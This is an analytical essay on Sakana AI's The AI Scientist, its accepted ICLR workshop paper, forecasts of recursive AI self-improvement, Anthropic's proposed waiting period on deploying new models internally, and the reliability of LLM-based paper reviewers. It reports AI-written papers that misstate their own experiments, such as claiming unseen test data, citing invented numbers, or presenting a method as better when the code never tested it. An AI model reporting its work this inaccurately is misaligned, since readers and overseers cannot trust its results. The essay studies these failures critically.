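The dates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on what companies and their employees report about themselves. Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic. They call METR's report their single biggest source of evidence, but its range is wide, and the same arithmetic gives an acceleration from AI of about 1.2 times at the bottom and 2.4 times at the top. An acceleration of 1.2 times would mean that a company has a useful tool, but it wouldn't show that its human researchers are about to become unnecessary.

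Anthropic's account is similar in direction but more cautious about dates. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. METR later estimated that progress had only doubled, which suggests how much of the increase in code did not lead to better models. Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet", it wrote, adding that this outcome was not inevitable.

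Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive sounded more alarmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He was using the term for a process that still has people in it, so this was less of a reversal than it seems. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", which is much closer to what the company had meant by the term in June.

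The main speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for AI research inside the company. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei compares the longer wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of waiting in the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days, because research continues in the meantime with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

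The proposal shows that Amodei thinks the loop runs through each company's newest model, which helps to build the next one. The AI Scientist uses models that other companies have already released, so the wait would hardly affect it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, has boasted of a $30 trillion market and is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A chief executive in that position has reasons to describe the company's models as powerful, and perhaps to favour rules that the company can easily meet. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objects instead that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. He calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". People who expect fast automation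 are now arguing about how to control it, and a workshop paper written with the models of early 2025 has little bearing on that.

The evidence from the companies has a gap where The AI Scientist is strongest, in doing research without human help. People still take part in the research that Anthropic's agents do on real frontier models. The AI Scientist gets no help during a run, but it works on small problems of no great importance. Full automation would have to work at the scale of frontier models and without human help, and neither body of evidence shows both.

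### Checkable work and open-ended work

A third group of researchers accepts that AI is improving quickly but doubts that this will lead to what the forecasters expect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study, among other things, how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They say they take recursive self-improvement seriously because their model of AI progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and they want early warning if they are wrong.

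Kapoor and colleagues object mainly that most evaluations of AI's research ability use tasks with answers a program can easily verify. AI has made rapid progress on those tasks, but the researchers see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended ones, where it is unclear what counts as success. In their own first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had written.

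This matters for the November forecast. In the runs that the AI Futures Project kept from its full model, AI in September 2026 typically already had the research taste of a median human researcher. Research taste is about as open-ended as a skill can get, so if Kapoor and colleagues are right, that assumption is too generous and the median date of February 2027 is too early. But they could be right about the chasm and METR could still be right about Anthropic, because the whole company would move faster if people chose the questions while agents wrote the code and ran the experiments. The disagreement is about what would happen if the agents had to work without those people.

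Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will limit how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how institutions could make drug testing faster. The argument seems right for society as a whole, but it applies less to an AI company, which can adopt its own tools at once and doesn't need a regulator's approval to change how its researchers work. A shortage of computing power or good ideas is more likely to hold back its research than slow institutions are.

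Their position is also a problem for critics who dismiss The AI Scientist because its papers are dull. Agents are quickly getting better at every task a program can check, and such tasks make up a large part of AI development.

### Where the readings part

The disagreements come down to five questions:

1. What does the accepted workshop paper show? For Sakana AI, it shows that a machine can do research from start to finish. For the critics, it mainly shows that a machine can satisfy reviewers. The forecasters don't need it to show anything.
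2. Do better models produce better research, or only better-looking papers? Sakana AI's forecast depends on the first answer. Mawhorter's list of faults is a reason to fear the second, since a paper can improve in every way that a reader notices and still be wrong.
3. Do the results make AI systems better? According to Amodei, this is already happening at the frontier companies. The AI Scientist's papers would have to lead to better models or better agents before they could count as part of the same process.
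4. How much can research agents do without people? The AI Futures Project expects them to replace the best human researchers in 2027, whereas Kapoor and colleagues think they can't yet do open-ended research at all.
5. Would a closed loop speed up progress, and for how long? The forecasters expect it to lead to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything. Sakana AI hopes to run such a loop on modest computing power. Kapoor and colleagues want to test claims about the loop before they assume that it ends in superintelligence.

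## What one accepted workshop paper shows

The AI Scientist's achievement was to turn a broad topic, without human editing, into a paper that three reviewers thought worth accepting. But the paper's experiment had faults that make its main finding nearly meaningless, and neither of the two published reviews mentions them. The acceptance is therefore poor evidence that AI can produce a correct paper, though it is good evidence that AI can produce a complete and convincing one.

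### The submission to ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the three leading conferences in machine learning. In 2025 it hosted a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", on the limits of deep learning, including promising ideas that failed. The organisers and the ICLR leadership let Lu and colleagues submit three papers by The AI Scientist, few enough not to overburden the reviewers. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in all.

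The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. The team submitted papers only to this workshop, so the accepted paper was not one success among many unreported attempts.

Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the reviewers' scores out of ten. A paper on compositional regularization (a way of training networks, explained below) got 6, 7 and 6. One on detecting crop pests got 3, 7 and 4, and one on mislabelled training data got 3 from every reviewer.

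The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that was accepted, because researchers had not settled whether AI-generated papers belong in the scientific record. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, in which they would have weighed the reviews and made a final decision. Sakana AI acknowledged in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage. But it ranked in about the top 45% at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and according to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. It is therefore fair to call the paper "accepted", although the word slightly overstates what happened.

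### What people did

Yamada and colleagues report that the system first produced about 20 ideas from the workshop's description, all on core machine-learning topics. The team wanted more applied work, so they changed the prompt to ask for ideas in areas such as finance, agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more. They picked two ideas from the first batch and one from the second. For each idea, they ran the whole pipeline several times with different random seeds, read the papers and submitted the best one.

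Within a run they changed nothing, and the system even kept to the workshop's page limit by itself.

The accounts differ on how the team chose which papers to submit. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues give three criteria: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. A year earlier, Sakana AI said the team submitted the three papers they thought were best, considering quality and diversity. Yamada and colleagues likewise mention overall coherence and scientific quality, and compare the process to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit.

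Three of the researchers (Lange, Yamada and Hu) each read and validated many generated papers and checked the code behind them. This was less of a technical check than the *Nature* list suggests. A professor who did the same for a student would be making a real contribution to what got submitted, though not writing the paper.

### The accepted paper

The paper is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has learned what 3, 4 and + mean can work out 3 + 4 without having seen that sum before. Neural networks often struggle with this, and The AI Scientist proposed adding a penalty during training to help.

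It used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal "hidden state" as it goes. If *h*ₜ is the hidden state after item *t*, and the sequence has *T* items, the network learns by minimising

*L* = *L*_main + λ × [1/(*T* − 1)] × Σ ‖*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*ₜ‖²

where *L*_main is the error in the network's answers. The second term is the penalty, which grows when the hidden state changes a lot from one item to the next, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The hope was that a network whose state changes gently would build up the meaning of an expression piece by piece.

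The original plan included two standard benchmarks for compositional generalization, machine translation, and comparisons with rival methods. The paper includes none of these. It tests the penalty only on made-up arithmetic expressions such as 3+4 and 7*2, with 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test expressions right. A larger λ made the hidden state change less, according to the paper, but didn't raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The AI Scientist concluded that the penalty doesn't help networks generalize, and that expressions with more operators are harder with or without it.

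This is a reasonable-looking negative result for a workshop on negative results. The trouble is in the code.

The AI Scientist wrote that the 200 test expressions were "not seen during training". When Yamada and colleagues generated the data again, they found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The true overlap is probably higher. The code they print picks two numbers from 1 to 9 and an operator, which gives 81 possible expressions per operator, or 162 with addition and multiplication. The training set is 1,000 random draws from these, so the chance that a given expression never appears in it is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The network had therefore already seen nearly every test question with its answer. With all four operators, it would still have seen about 95% of them.

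The team's 57% probably comes from counting each distinct expression once. Two hundred draws from 162 possible expressions contain about 115 different ones, which is 57% of 200.

The test mostly measured how well the network remembered its training data, so no result from it could show whether the penalty helps with unseen combinations.

The second fault is that the code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each input symbol, while the equation in the paper applies it to the hidden states. A 3 has the same embedding wherever it appears, so penalising the difference between neighbouring embeddings pushes the network to represent 3, + and 4 more similarly, which has little to do with how it combines them. Yamada and colleagues treat this mainly as unclear notation, but it seems more serious, because the paper reports the failure of a method that the system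 never tried.

They also found a number of smaller errors:

- The system added an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, and wrote that this made no significant difference. Its own plot showed accuracy rising to 100%.
- One caption described falling accuracy where the plot showed rising loss.
- The appendix listed settings that the code had not used, including a dropout rate of 0.2 where the real one was 0.3.
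- The paper credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997.

To check the result, the team reran the code with numbers from 10 to 19. Accuracy fell from 100% to 56% with attention and from 85% to 0% without it, so the original task had been too easy.

Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reviews. One gave the paper a 7 and liked the idea of "squeezing the hidden representation", which the code did not do. The other gave it a 6 and chose a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. They asked for more intuition about the penalty, other kinds of network and more realistic tasks. These requests were sensible, but the reviewers assumed that the experiment worked. Neither asked how a thousand single-digit sums could leave 200 new ones for the test, though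 few reviewers have time to check such details.

Sakana AI defends its choice of workshop by arguing that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes. That is true, but a negative result is useful to others only if the idea itself failed. A good idea also shows no improvement when its test is broken, so a system that writes buggy code will produce many negative results, and readers can't tell which ones are meaningful without checking the code.

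The team gave the paper 5 out of 10 as a workshop paper and 4 as a conference paper. They called it technically sound, which is generous given that its test set consisted almost entirely of training data. They judged only the compositional regularization paper good enough for the workshop, and none of the three papers good enough for the main ICLR conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year.

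### One acceptance in three

If the three papers were a random sample of the system's output, the 95% confidence interval for its true acceptance rate would run from about 1% to 91%. The result would fit a system whose papers are almost always rejected or one whose papers are accepted more often than the average human author's.

With the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, three average submissions would include at least one acceptance 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). At the main conference's 32% rate, the figure would be 69%. Three average workshop submissions would also yield one acceptance or none about 22% of the time, so one acceptance out of three is little evidence that the system is either better or worse than the average human author.

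Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could surely get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. She added that such a student might need a whole semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. The system's paper took no more than 15 hours and, according to Clune, cost around $140. If a machine can work that fast, it matters less that its work is mediocre, provided a person or a program can pick out the good papers.

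### Did selection change only the cost?

The interval of 1% to 91% is valid only for a random sample, but the team chose three ideas out of about 40 and then the best of several papers for each. Nobody knows how often the system's papers would be accepted without this selection.

Lu and colleagues reply that selection only saved money, and they are right for a limited purpose. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, not how often it does so. Discarding the other papers does not make the accepted one worse, so selection does not undermine that test.

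Selection matters a great deal, though, when judging how good the system is. Suppose only one in 20 of its papers is good enough for the workshop. Someone who can recognise a good paper and reads 40 of them will find at least one good one 87% of the time. The submission could then look just like one from a system whose papers are good enough half the time.

The reply also leaves out the work of judging the papers. If the team had run all 40 ideas five times each, the resulting 200 papers would have cost about $28,000 at Clune's $140 a paper, which is not much for an AI company. But somebody would still have had to read them all and check their code. Yamada and colleagues note that they could have skipped the final selection by sending everything to peer review. The reviewers would then have had to select from 200 papers, nearly five times as many as the workshop reviewed in total.

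Selecting papers is also hard, even for experts. Of the three papers the team picked, one got the lowest scores from every reviewer. The accepted paper passed a check that its code implemented the idea, even though the code penalised the wrong part of the network. An AI system that selected its own papers would have to do better than this or it would pass on such errors. The Automated Reviewer reads only the finished PDF, so it would be unlikely to find a mistake in the code.

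### The 2024 version in other hands

Nobody outside the team chose the workshop papers or ran the system that wrote them. But Beel and colleagues ran the older, template-based version with a GPT-4o model from May 2024. Their test is dated, but it gives some idea of what the system's output looks like before anyone selects the best.

The system added ten ideas to the two it was given, all on making recommender systems use less energy. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't fix. It labelled all 12 ideas as new, including micro-batching (updating a model on a few examples at a time), a well-known technique. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

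One of The AI Scientist's failures resembles the problem with the accepted workshop paper. A standard way to evaluate a model is to split the data into *k* parts and train it *k* times, each time testing on the part left out. Beel and colleagues suggested a variant that saves energy by using a smaller number of parts, *e*, when that is enough. The AI Scientist planned to test *e* at 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its code ran and its paper looked finished, but the comparison was worthless because it left *e* at 2 throughout and didn't rerun the standard method. The paper still presented the variant as the better performer, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design.

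The seven papers cost $42 in language model fees, or $6 each. Beel and colleagues thought Sakana AI's figure of $15 was realistic for more complex work. They also spent about 25 hours on the papers, or 3.5 hours each, not counting installation. They estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to write something similar.

In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan repeated the test on a smaller scale with the same model and got similar results. Three of eight experiments failed, and the system marked four of five known ideas as new. Each paper cost about €9. Papoyan judged novelty informally and was a student at Beel's university, so this check is useful but not fully independent.

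The template-free version of 2025 addressed many of these faults, at least in its design. The accepted paper shows how far the changes went:

| Fault in the 2024 version | Change in the template-free version | In the accepted paper |
|---|---|---|
| A person had to write the starting code | The system writes it | No human code, but a serious bug in the data |
| A bug could end the project | The search tree keeps other attempts alive and repairs failed ones | The code ran |
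| One small dataset, supplied by the user | The system can download public datasets | Only made-up arithmetic |
| Missing or repeated figures | A vision-language model checks the figures | Complete figures, but some wrong captions |
| No measure of statistical uncertainty | The system repeats the best experiments with new random seeds | Plots with an error band that the text never explains |
| Few, mostly old references | The system searches the literature while forming the idea | More recent references, but a textbook cited for the LSTM |
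| Wrong or invented numbers | The prompt for the final plots forbids invented data | Some settings that differ from the code |

The textbook is *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Beel and colleagues had already noticed that it appeared repeatedly in the older version's papers.

The redesign helped most with faults that a program can detect, such as a crash or a missing figure. It helped much less when the code runs and the paper looks fine but the experiment doesn't test what it should. Neither version has a step that reliably compares the paper's claims with what the code did. Better foundation models may make such errors rarer, but in 2025 people had to find them.

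### Other AI-written papers

Another AI system also had papers pass workshop review in the spring of 2025. Autoscience Institute, a start-up, submitted four papers by its system Carl to ICLR workshops. Three passed double-blind review, with varying levels of human involvement, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

Sakana AI disputes how much such papers count. In a footnote that doesn't name Autoscience but evidently refers to it, Sakana AI says that people wrote the related-work section, polished the language and edited the citations by hand. It also says that the papers went to a "tiny papers" track with lower requirements, and that reviewers on average recommended rejection. Sakana AI is a competitor with its own claim to be first, so it has a reason to stress this. But the distinction is fair, because nobody edited the text of The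 AI Scientist's paper.

Carl's next result was closer to Sakana AI's. In April 2025 Autoscience announced that an ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by Carl, and that humans had edited only its citations and formatting (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*).

The strongest case is a paper on the security of language models by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. In 2025, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted it for the main programme of its conference, the leading one on language processing. This was a much higher bar than a workshop. According to ACL (2025), the main programme took 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20%. In its announcement, which appears on the forum LessWrong as *zochi publishes a paper*, Intology says the paper's final score put it in the top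 8.2% of submissions.

Intology overstates Zochi's role when it says that Zochi passed peer review "independently". People gave Zochi only a general research area, and it chose the question, designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. But people made the figures, formatted the citations, fixed minor errors, and verified all the results and code before submission. They also wrote the entire rebuttal to the reviewers' objections without Zochi. ICLR workshops had already accepted a preliminary version. Intology submitted only this paper because it thought the contribution valuable enough, so people again chose what to submit, and the acceptance rate for unselected papers is unknown.

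Even so, this is better evidence of research ability than the ICLR workshop paper, because the reviewers were stricter and people had checked that the results held up. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, because someone might catch a fault like the one in the arithmetic test during the checking or the rebuttal. The Agentic Scientist's paper at ALIFE 2026 has the same problem, since the team checked every claim in it.

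In July 2026 the Vector Institute wrote that no AI-generated paper had yet met the standard for a main conference. That is true only if human help with figures, checking and rebuttal disqualifies Zochi's paper. That rule is defensible but strict, and people also checked the code of The AI Scientist's paper and chose it from among others. None of these systems has met the strictest standard, which requires the machine to also select the work worth submitting.

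Open tests of fully AI-written papers against human ones may become harder to run. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written submissions. A workshop at NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference, has a separate track for AI-led papers and a trial of AI reviewing. Separate tracks make disclosure easier, but they lose the most useful part of the 2025 experiment, in which the same reviewers judged papers by people and machines without knowing which was which.

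## Whether better models produce better research

The forecast that later versions of The AI Scientist will do much better research depends on its papers improving as foundation models do. Three papers at one workshop aren't enough to test this. Lu and colleagues tested it by having the Automated Reviewer score papers written with older and newer models, so the evidence is only as reliable as those scores.

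### How the team checked the Automated Reviewer

The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Its input is the text of the PDF, without the figures. Its five reviews come from the same prompt and differ only because a language model's output is partly random. A sixth call plays the area chair, with a prompt that calls for caution and consensus. None of the six calls searches the literature, so the program's judgments of novelty depend on what o4-mini learned in training.

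Lu and colleagues validated it on ICLR submissions whose acceptance decisions are public. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and, in case o4-mini had memorised those decisions, a separate set from 2025, after the model's training data ends.

Three measures matter here. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the papers rejected by the conference that the program accepts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of the accepted papers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy averages the program's success on the two groups:

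balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − FPR) + (1 − FNR)]

A coin toss scores 50% on this measure, and so does rejecting every paper. Rejecting every paper would score higher on ordinary accuracy, because conferences reject most papers.

The human benchmark comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Lu and colleagues treat one committee's decisions as correct and measure how often the other agreed. The other committee accepted only 99 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted, and 96 of the 558 that the first had rejected. Human peer review is so noisy that any reviewer, human or machine, will score poorly when measured against it.

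| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Sakana AI takes these results to suggest that the program is "as reliable as human reviewers". By balanced accuracy it is, but on the 2025 papers it tended to make the opposite errors. People rejected half of the good papers and accepted few bad ones, while the program accepted half of the bad papers and rejected few good ones. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference, because swapping the two error rates doesn't change it.

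### What the error rates mean for generated papers

The difference matters most when good papers are rare. Suppose The AI Scientist writes 1,000 papers and 100 of them deserve acceptance, meaning a human committee would take them. With its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of the 100 good papers and 468 of the 900 bad ones, so only about 15% of the papers it accepts would be good. A committee with the NeurIPS error rates would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24% of its accepted papers would be good.

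Neither filters papers well, but the program's approval is especially weak evidence, since it raises the chance that a paper is good only from 10% to 15%. Its rejections are more useful, since only 17 of the 449 papers it rejects, or about 4%, are good. These figures hold only if the error rates measured on ordinary conference submissions also apply to papers by The AI Scientist, which the validation did not test.

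Sakana AI also points out that the program beat the human benchmark on F1 score, with 0.67 on the 2025 papers against the benchmark's 0.49. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that are good with the share of good papers that get accepted, and it rises when the pool contains more good papers. About 44% of the papers in the 2025 ICLR set were accepted, against 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. A program that accepted every paper in the ICLR set would get an F1 score of 0.61, so beating 0.49 shows very little about how well a program judges papers.

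Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between conferences is inexact. They had little choice, because ICLR is the only main machine-learning conference that publishes all its decisions, and the NeurIPS experiment is the only modern one in which two committees judged the same papers. Still, the program and the human committees judged different pools of papers, and error rates depend on how many borderline papers a pool contains.

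The reviewer's leniency is partly due to its prompt. When Lu and colleagues added an instruction to reject in cases of doubt, the false positive rate fell to 0.18 and the false negative rate rose to 0.41. With that instruction, the reviewer accepted bad papers about as often as the human committee did and rejected good ones less often. In the example above, about 27% of accepted papers would then be good. Lu and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement overall and kept the original prompt. That choice is defensible for comparing average scores, but wrong for a system that has to decide which of its own papers to trust.

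The choice of model makes an even bigger difference. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of o4-mini, the reviewer accepted 74% of the papers the conference had rejected. With GPT-4o, it rejected 88% of the papers the conference had accepted.

The team also tried the program on the three workshop submissions. With its usual prompt, the program rated all three below the bar for a conference. After the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. This is some evidence that the program can predict human reviewers' judgments, but weaker evidence that it can judge research quality, since nearly all of that paper's test questions were also in the paper's training data.

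### Scores against release date

The main evidence that better models produce better research is a graph of Automated Reviewer scores for papers written with models from GPT-4 (2023) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Scores rise with the model's release date, which accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). Each point averages six papers for the template-free version (two write-ups for each of three ideas) and three papers for the template-based version.

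Lu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.00001. The graph has 13 labeled points, and a fit to 13 averages with this R² would have a p-value of about 0.006, so they presumably counted each paper separately. But papers by the same model share a release date, so six of them don't provide six independent data points on the effect of release date. The trend is probably real, but less certain than the p-value suggests.

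One fitted line also covers both versions of The AI Scientist. If the newer models ran mostly in the newer version, part of the rise comes from that version's better scaffold.

The team's own 2024 tests show how loosely release date tracks ability. These are the average scores of the papers that four models produced from each template:

| Model | Point-pattern template | Language-model template | Template on delayed learning ("grokking") |
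|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.97 | 2.89 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 2.61 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 1.3 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Llama was the newest of the four and did by far the worst. The graph of release dates includes only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it omits Llama and DeepSeek, and a point for Llama would have weakened the trend. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is how The AI Scientist will do with the best model available. But then the trend only describes the progress of three leading companies, and a model won't necessarily do better just because it is newer.

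Lu and colleagues also read many of these papers and thought Claude's were the best and GPT-4o's second best. They write that the Automated Reviewer's scores validate this ranking. The scores put Claude first on all three templates, but they put DeepSeek ahead of GPT-4o on two of them. The Automated Reviewer seems able to distinguish a strong model from a very weak one, but less able to rank models that are close in quality.

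The scores are low. On the ten-point NeurIPS scale, 3 means "reject", 4 "borderline reject", 5 "borderline accept" and 6 "weak accept". Lu and colleagues consider a 4 roughly borderline for a workshop, and say that papers by recent models approach that level on average. The AI Scientist's papers have therefore gone from clear rejections to nearly borderline for a workshop in two years.

### Scores against the size of the search

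A smaller experiment tested whether more test-time compute helps. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout and gave the last two stages of the search tree a total of 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes. The scores of the resulting papers rose with the number of nodes.

Each of the graph's four points is based on six papers, again two for each of three ideas, according to the supplement. The Automated Reviewer scored each paper five times, so the graph marks each point "n = 30", which could be mistaken for 30 papers. Scoring a paper repeatedly averages out the reviewer's randomness but doesn't measure how much papers differ from one another. If most of the variation is between papers, the error bars should be up to √5 (about 2.2) times as long.

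The effect is also modest. The graph's vertical axis runs from 3.2 to 4.0, so using eight times as many nodes raised the score by at most 0.8 points, or about 0.27 points per doubling. At that rate, going from a 4 to a 6 would take seven or eight more doublings, or roughly 180 times as many nodes, if the gains continued at all.

This experiment is still closer to a scaling law than the result Sakana AI called one, because the number of nodes at least measures computing power, unlike a release date. But four points over an eightfold range are too few to establish a law. Both graphs also plot the score another model gives a paper, whereas an ordinary scaling law predicts an error that a computer can measure exactly. If that score depends on the quality of the writing as well as the research, newer models could raise it just by writing better.

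### Do language models reward good research or good writing?

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of which were accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, with instructions to leave the claims and evidence unchanged. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions (such as "appears" or "tends to") per thousand words, and the confident ones had 0.8. Six language models then reviewed both versions, scoring them on a ten-point scale.

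| Reviewing model | Average score, confident version | Average score, cautious version | Papers accepted only in the confident version | Papers accepted only in the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
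| GLM-4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Every model gave the confident versions higher average scores, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The largest difference equals the full range of the axis on the graph of search nodes. Gemma and Qwen accepted almost everything, which is the only reason their decisions rarely changed. GPT-5.5 gave the same papers an average of 3.6 and Qwen gave them 8.0, so a score means little unless you know which model gave it.

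This doesn't show that confident writing caused Sakana AI's trend. Most of the effect came from lower scores for hedged versions, and ordinary papers hedge very little. Only two of the six models scored the confident versions significantly higher than the original papers. Whether the English read like a native speaker's also made little difference. The models tested did not include o4-mini.

The study does show that a model can agree closely with human reviewers and still favor confident papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for them, yet it matched human scores better than human reviewers matched one another (0.882 against 0.835). It would have passed a validation like the one Lu and colleagues did. A research system that learned from such a reviewer would learn to leave out statements of uncertainty, which are often the most useful part of a paper for anyone checking it.

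The evidence on whether language models favour text written by language models is mixed. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that they preferred papers written by language models, and that scores for human papers rose as a language model polished more of the text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully automated reviews did not especially favour papers that people had written with a language model's help. Both findings can be true, because a paper written entirely by a model, as The AI Scientist's papers are, differs more from human work than one a model helped with.

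Findings on the leniency of automated reviewers are more consistent. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found that machine and human ratings differed most on the weakest papers, some of which automated reviewers would accept and people would reject. This fits the Automated Reviewer's high false positive rate. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that language models gave higher ratings than people did. In that study, 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

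Leniency alone doesn't create a trend, since a reviewer that adds a point to every paper raises the scores of papers from old and new models equally. It could even hide progress. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which the ratings in fully machine-written reviews were too similar to separate good papers from bad. When a reviewer's ratings vary that little, a large improvement in research might raise the score only slightly.

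So the bias could run in either direction. Researchers could test this by having a single model rewrite all the papers in the same style before the Automated Reviewer scores them. If the trend remained, better prose could not be the explanation. A measure of the research that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper would be even better, and Sakana AI's next system included one.

### The comparison in The Agentic Scientist

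In October 2026, Ha's team at Sakana AI reported 70 runs of The Agentic Scientist. The runs covered five research tasks, each attempted with 14 combinations of a foundation model and a coding tool. The tools were Codex, Claude Code, Pi and OpenCode, which let a model edit files and run programs. Every run explored 20 rounds of ideas and ended with a paper. Because each task had a fixed numerical test, such as a model's error on held-out data, the team could compare the Automated Reviewer's assessment of a paper with how well its method worked.

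Newer models again tended to get higher scores, more clearly among Claude models than among GPT models. The reviewer was still o4-mini, by then a year and a half old and much weaker than the models that wrote the papers.

The coding tool mattered less than the model inside it. OpenCode was the worst tool with GPT-5.6 Sol but the best with Claude Opus 5, and the tools made by the model developers had no consistent advantage. This supports Sakana AI's view that a research system can improve largely through newer models, though anyone who builds a similar system can use them too.

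Ha's team ranked the runs within each task, once by measured performance on the numerical test and once by reviewer score, and found a correlation of 0.44 across all 70 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.23 to 0.61. The relationship was positive on four tasks, strongest on hyperparameter optimisation, and nearly absent on learned optimisation, in which a neural network learns how to train other networks.

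This is good evidence that the scores reflect more than style. They are still a poor guide to performance, since a correlation of 0.44 leaves about 80% of the variation in ranks unexplained. A reviewer that just gave higher scores to papers reporting large improvements would also produce some correlation, because runs that do better on the test have better numbers to report.

The highest-scoring paper on each task gives a better idea of what the reviewer was rewarding:

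- On learned optimisation, the winning system was still close to chance on one of the unseen datasets. Its small advantage over the reference came mainly from one training run that did not break down.
- For sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, it cut reconstruction error by 29–54%. But fitting took about 40 times as long, and one test of the features themselves got worse.
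- On tables of data that differ from the training data, balanced accuracy rose from 0.606 to 0.778 while ordinary accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.766.
- On hyperparameter optimisation, it replaced a simple local search with a Gaussian process and a rule called Expected Improvement, a textbook combination.
- For world models, it reduced prediction error in the video game Pong by 49% against the reference, with one random seed per setting.

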